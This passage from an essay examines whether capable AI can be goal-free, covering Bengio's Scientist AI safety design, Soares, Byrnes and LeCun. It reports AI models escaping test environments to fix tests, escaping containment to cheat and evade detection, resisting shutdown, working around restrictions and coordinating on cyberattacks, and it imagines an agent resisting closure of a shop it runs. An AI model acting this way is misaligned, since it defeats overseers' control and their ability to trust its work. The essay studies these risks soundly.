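If 5% of such pills work, and companies make the claim for 90% of the pills that work and 60% of those that don't, the website's claim raises the probability that this pill works from 5% to only about 7%. If a clinical trial then finds a benefit, and trials find one for 80% of the pills that work and 5% of those that don't, the probability rises to about 56%. Such exact calculations are impossible for most real questions, so a neural network has to approximate them. The network can answer immediately, or a second component, the Explainer, can first propose further hidden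 statements that might matter, which the system then averages over.

The training also has to be what Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariant. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and training must not reward or penalize it for anything that happens after an answer is released. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer at the World Cup who wants his forecasts to be accurate. If he plays for Brazil, he can predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly. If training rewarded forecasts for coming true after people had read them, a Predictor could likewise learn to make its forecasts come true. It may still forecast the effects of its own answers when someone asks, because those effects are facts about the world like any others.

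In the third stage, ordinary code called the scaffold decides whether to release an answer. It asks the Predictor how likely some specified harm is if the answer goes out and how likely it is if the answer doesn't, then compares the two:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability of harm with the answer and $p_0$ the probability without it. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps work and a 30% chance of harm if the user learns this. If the chance of harm without the answer is 1%, $\Delta$ is about 3.7. A limit of 0.5 would let the risk rise only from 1% to about 1.6%, so the scaffold withholds the answer.

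So the system as a whole still relies on criteria. People choose which harms count and how much risk to accept, and they write those choices into code that others can inspect. The Predictor estimates how likely a harm is without treating it as bad. Evaluation is harder to remove from the Explainer, which has to propose statements worth considering when an enormous number of possible statements aren't.

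### The safety theorem and LawZero's progress

Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a chosen harm too far even with the scaffold's checks in place:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \leq C \times R$$

Untrained Predictors are sorted into groups whose members have about the same error, and $R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. $C$ is the most by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ is one in a million and $C$ is 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in 10,000.

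The proof takes only a few lines. Showing that $C$ and $R$ are small is harder, and neither can be computed directly in practice. The argument that $R$ is small is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In one example, a mental health chatbot harms 100 users through 100 wrongly approved replies each. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one in $10^{20000}$ would make all 10,000.

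That figure depends heavily on the errors being independent. A Predictor that underrates slow psychological harm could make all 10,000 mistakes for that one reason. Bengio and colleagues call the number illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. They also concede that dangerous Predictors could be far less rare if the training objective barely penalises errors in the harmful directions. The theorem is most useful for identifying what to measure.

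According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build this alternative, with $40 million from philanthropists. LawZero published the safety case in July 2026. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the case doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the Predictor, and that agentic extensions are among its current research directions. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip company NVIDIA to help train and evaluate the main components at scale.

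The safety paper lists requirements for rewriting the data but gives no finished algorithm, and it leaves tests of several key assumptions to future work. The Scientist AI proposal therefore offers reasons to think a highly capable system could be prediction-only, but researchers still have to find out how capable such a system would be.

### Systems that choose what to look at

Gwern expects agents to beat tools, partly for economic reasons. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, even infinitely fast software can at most double the firm's speed. In chess contests that paired people with programs, the people at first chose most of the moves. From around 2007, as the programs improved, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including mistakes as small as a misplaced click.

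Those are reasons to expect that people will build agents, whether or not a goal-free AI is possible. Gwern's other argument, which does bear on that possibility, is that agents will also be more intelligent, because the skills a system uses to choose actions help it choose what to compute, which data to learn from and which experiments to run.

A program can learn much more effectively when its own choices determine what data it gets. Suppose it has to find the temperature at which a glue fails, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. If it gets test results at random temperatures, it needs roughly a thousand of them to find the limit to within about a degree. If it chooses each test, it can halve the remaining range every time, so ten tests are enough. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves and played like a professional. It became superhuman after practising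 against itself, which took it into positions absent from the human games.

Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool, since the agent can always decline to act. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

But the program that tests glue has no standing goal. It evaluates each possible test by how much the result will narrow the range, a criterion the engineer supplied, and it stops after the tenth test. AlphaGo, likewise, does nothing between games. So Gwern's argument is strong against a system that learns only from fixed data, and it suggests that working without internal evaluation is very inefficient. But it does little to challenge the claims about supplied criteria and standing goals.

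Bengio and colleagues defend the prediction-only claim by moving the choices from the Predictor to the scaffold, which can search databases or run simulations and pass the results to the Predictor. If a learned component picks the searches, it should be scored only on how much they improve the Predictor's accuracy, not on what happens in the world afterwards. This recovers part of what Gwern says tools lack. It can't recover everything, because training the Predictor itself by trial and error with feedback from the world would break the conditions of the safety argument. DeepSeek's R1-Zero became much better at mathematics through trial and error. Such training might be compatible with Bengio's rule if the set of problems is fixed, because a program can check the answers without affecting the outside world, but learning to run a company by trial and error wouldn't be.

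In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong describes another way a tool might turn into an agent. He imagines an owner asking a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the owner's resources. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be smarter than anyone the owner could hire, so the best plan may be to let it take over the work. The tool can recommend this without wanting to be free. The owner can refuse, or ask only for plans that people carry out, but the resulting plans will often be worse.

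### Obstacles, persistence and wanting

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued more directly against goal-free AI in 2023. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, he claimed that being good at long tasks and acting as if one wants something are more or less the same fact. He reasoned that plans keep meeting obstacles, so a system that completes long projects must keep returning to its target despite them. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense" and makes no claim about feelings. People don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

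Training that rewards finishing long projects strongly rewards persistence. If a system has a 10% chance of giving up at each of 20 obstacles in a project, it will finish about 12% of its projects. If that chance falls to 1%, it will finish about 82%. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* tested AI agents on simple exercises meant to measure qualities such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on one adaptability exercise had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems. A generally better model would probably do well on both, though, so the correlation doesn't show that adaptability causes the success.

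Soares also claims, as he admits with even less argument, that a system may pursue a different target from the one its makers trained it on. Human desires for food, warmth and admiration once led people to have many descendants, but the invention of birth control showed that people had never been aiming at descendants as such. An AI trained to finish projects might similarly end up with various aims that merely went along with finishing them, and an attempt to switch it off would then be another obstacle to those aims.

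The weak point in Soares's argument is that his definition of "wanting" covers two different cases. In the first, the user controls the goal. A user can ask a language model how to get the most of X in spite of every obstacle, then ask the same about Y, and if the model works equally hard on both, it meets the definition of wanting each in turn. In the second, the model has a standing goal, which the user can't change by changing the request. The danger Soares describes requires a standing goal, so one can accept that success at long tasks brings the first kind of wanting and still doubt that it brings the second.

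Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like AI might behave, reviewed the post and listed three possible solutions. First, a system might want to finish a project but want even more to be honest and helpful. Second, it might want things in a way that doesn't lead it to resist its owners. For instance, people could reward each step for looking sensible to them instead of rewarding the final result, though Byrnes has doubts about how practical that is. Third, people could decide not to build systems that complete long projects by themselves. Under the first two, the system still has goals, but they are meant to be safe. Only the third keeps AI goal-free, and there is economic pressure to build the systems it rules out.

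Events since 2023 give Soares some support. At that time, he could treat models' weakness at long tasks and their lack of apparent desire as one observation. Models now complete tasks of more than a day, and some persist in them despite obstacles. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, mentions that OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes incidents during 2026 in which agents escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection. In most of these cases, the models were persisting in a task that someone had assigned. Bengio also reports agents coordinating toward goals that nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks, which is closer to what Soares fears.

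### Keeping good thoughts and finding new ones

Byrnes offers another argument for built-in valuation, starting with people. The introduction to his *Valence series* describes valence as a brain signal that determines whether each thought stays or is discarded. If someone thinks of opening the window and the signal is positive, the idea stays and may lead to action. If the signal is negative, the brain discards the idea and searches, partly at random, for another. He compares this to a bacterium that keeps swimming straight while things are going well and otherwise tumbles in a new direction.

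This signal differs from pleasure. A person who is cold may find the thought of getting a sweater from upstairs motivating without enjoying the climb. Rejecting a thought doesn't have to feel bad either. Someone solving an equation might consider subtracting 3 from both sides, see that it won't help, and try something else.

On this theory, valence is essential for planning because a planner must keep promising partial plans and drop the rest. Byrnes extends this point to machines that think as the brain does. To have a new idea, such a machine would have to search among thoughts nobody has had before, and it would need some signal of which ones are worth pursuing. Copying human text provides less guidance the further the search moves from what people have written.

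Byrnes says it should feel almost tautological that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence. Whatever motivates an action counts as part of its valence, which makes valence hard to do without but also less like a goal. In reinforcement learning terms, he calls it a mixture of a reward and a value function. Some of it comes from innate drives such as hunger and pain, and some comes from anticipating results, as when walking to the shop appeals because there is food there. Hunger is a standing goal in people, since it returns every day and prompts action without any instruction. A machine could have the anticipatory part, measured against whatever task it currently has, without anything that corresponds to hunger.

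LawZero proposes a design in which a generator suggests ideas and a neutral estimator judges them. This is meant to allow creative thought without giving the system preferences about what happens in the world, but it only partly answers Byrnes. A chemist looking for a better battery could ask the estimator how likely each of a million materials is to work. But new ideas usually come from following a half-formed thought, and the generator has to choose which of those to develop. It could learn to prefer thoughts that later improve the estimator's predictions. That preference is still a form of internal evaluation, but because it favors accuracy, it gives the system less reason to interfere with the world, as long as training never rewards the system for making the world more predictable.

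### A design with drives built in

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, went in nearly the opposite direction from Bengio. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system with a separate module that measures how bad its situation is. One part of the module, the intrinsic cost, is fixed by design and plays the role of pain or hunger. Another part, a critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The system imagines what different actions would lead to and picks the sequence with the lowest total of

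$$C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)$$

where $IC(s)$ is the intrinsic cost of an imagined situation $s$ and $TC(s)$ is the critic's estimate of the cost to come.

A cleaning robot with a low battery might have to choose between finishing the floor and recharging first. Finishing the floor has an intrinsic cost of 2 now and a predicted cost of 6 later, when the robot will be stranded. Recharging costs 3 now, because the floor stays dirty, and 1 later. The totals are 8 and 4, so the robot goes to its charger without being told to. Another module can change how much each cost counts for the current task, but the basic costs persist across tasks. They are standing goals, which LeCun deliberately included in the design. He also expected such machines to have something equivalent to emotions, arising from the intrinsic cost or from the critic's prediction of it.

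Someone who thinks that competent planning needs evaluative drives could build this machine and test whether it outperforms the alternatives. So far the design shows that drives are one way to organise a planner, but not that they are necessary, and language models have become very capable without a separate cost module. One safety advantage of the design is that the people who choose the costs know what they chose. A language model may pick up its preferences from text and training, and nobody has a complete list of them.

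### What the patients can be evidence against

People often cite patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex against the claims that an AI can reason well with supplied criteria and without standing goals. One such patient, Elliot, did well on problems a psychologist set for him but badly at running his own life, and they conclude that a competent mind needs values of its own.

The games played by patients with vmPFC damage test the claim about supplied criteria better than the patients' biographies do. In the Iowa Gambling Task, the patients had a criterion but still lost because they failed either to learn what the decks were worth or to act on what they had learned. The claim assumes an agent has both abilities. Evidence against it would have to come from a patient who estimates and acts normally but has no standards except those other people provide. No such patient appears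 in the studies of vmPFC damage, and the patients played better than healthy people in Shiv's investment game, which had a clear criterion and known odds.

Elliot's trouble with restaurants does point to a real difficulty. The request "Find somewhere good for dinner" doesn't specify how to weigh the menu against the travel time. A person would decide using their own tastes, and an AI also needs some basis for deciding. It could ask the user, but an assistant that asked about everything would be tiresome. In practice it will rely on what it learned about people's preferences in training. If "supplied" criteria are only those the user wrote down, hardly any useful assistant can get by on them. If they also include what the AI learned in training, the claim can still hold, but it becomes much harder to check because the criteria don't appear in the request.

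The cases have almost no bearing on the claim about standing goals, because Elliot had plenty of goals of his own. His history is a warning about unstable valuation, which could ruin an AI's projects just as easily whether or not it has standing goals.

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex provides weak evidence against the claim that a capable AI can do without internal evaluation. The evidence is only indirect, since patients with this damage still have preferences.

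Auto-activation deficit, in which people do almost nothing until someone prompts them, is far closer to having no standing goals. The two stroke patients passed formal tests, which suggests that people can perform competently on request without starting actions themselves. If the parallel with machines held completely, a system without standing goals would answer well and then do nothing, which would be encouraging for Karnofsky and Drexler.

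The comparison between these patients and a goal-free machine holds only in part. The patients took only short tests, so we don't know whether they could have carried out a project lasting months. Their injuries also took away more than standing goals. A machine would not start actions on its own because nobody had built it to, so it wouldn't necessarily share the patients' other losses.

The deficit also suggests a drawback of keeping an AI goal-free. The woman on the beach felt the sun burning her and didn't move. An AI that monitors a chemical plant and has no standing concern for the people inside might notice a leak that its instructions don't mention and do nothing. Its makers could add an instruction to report any danger, but each such instruction works more like a standing goal.

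The stroke patients depended on other people for constant direction, and people get tired. In a language model agent, software prompts the network for the next step as soon as the last one is finished, and it can do so for weeks. The network may be as inert as the patients when the software stops, but while the software runs, the combined system keeps going by itself, and that system is what people have to deal with.

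### When a long task looks like a standing goal

Suppose someone asks an agent to run a small online shop for a year. The agent has to keep its login working, keep some money in the account and keep itself running. In week 30 it notices that its login will expire on Sunday and renews it, though nobody asked it to. By then, the aim of keeping access has lasted through hundreds of smaller jobs, and it has now led the agent to act. Someone who watched only that week would call this aim a standing goal.

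The difference should appear when the owner closes the shop. If the agent then lets the login lapse, keeping access was only part of the task. If it keeps renewing the login, it is pursuing access that the task no longer requires, and if it tries to prevent the closure, it is putting that access ahead of the owner's decision.

Some evidence from experiments and from use is worrying. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which some leading models resisted shutdown while a task was incomplete. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had sometimes worked around restrictions to finish their tasks. In these cases the models put a subgoal ahead of a limit that people had set, which can do harm even without a standing goal. These cases don't show that the models would have kept pursuing anything after the task was over.

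Training might give a system a standing goal that nobody chose. Access, money and continued operation are useful for nearly every long task, so a system rewarded for finishing thousands of them could acquire a habit of securing all three, whatever the request. The habit would persist across tasks, and if it could also start action without a request, it would be a standing goal. Several of the goal-free proposals contain a partial remedy. Bengio's rule against learning from consequences would remove the reward, at least for the Predictor, and Drexler's services would finish a small job and stop before securing any of the three became very useful.

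Keeping jobs short does less to keep a system goal-free if the system saves notes between sessions. Many agents end a session by saving a file so that the next session can continue the work. If that file contains the line "always keep the login active", the next session will follow it, even if the network has no preference about logins and the owner has changed the task. An owner who wants to close the shop would also have to find and delete that line.
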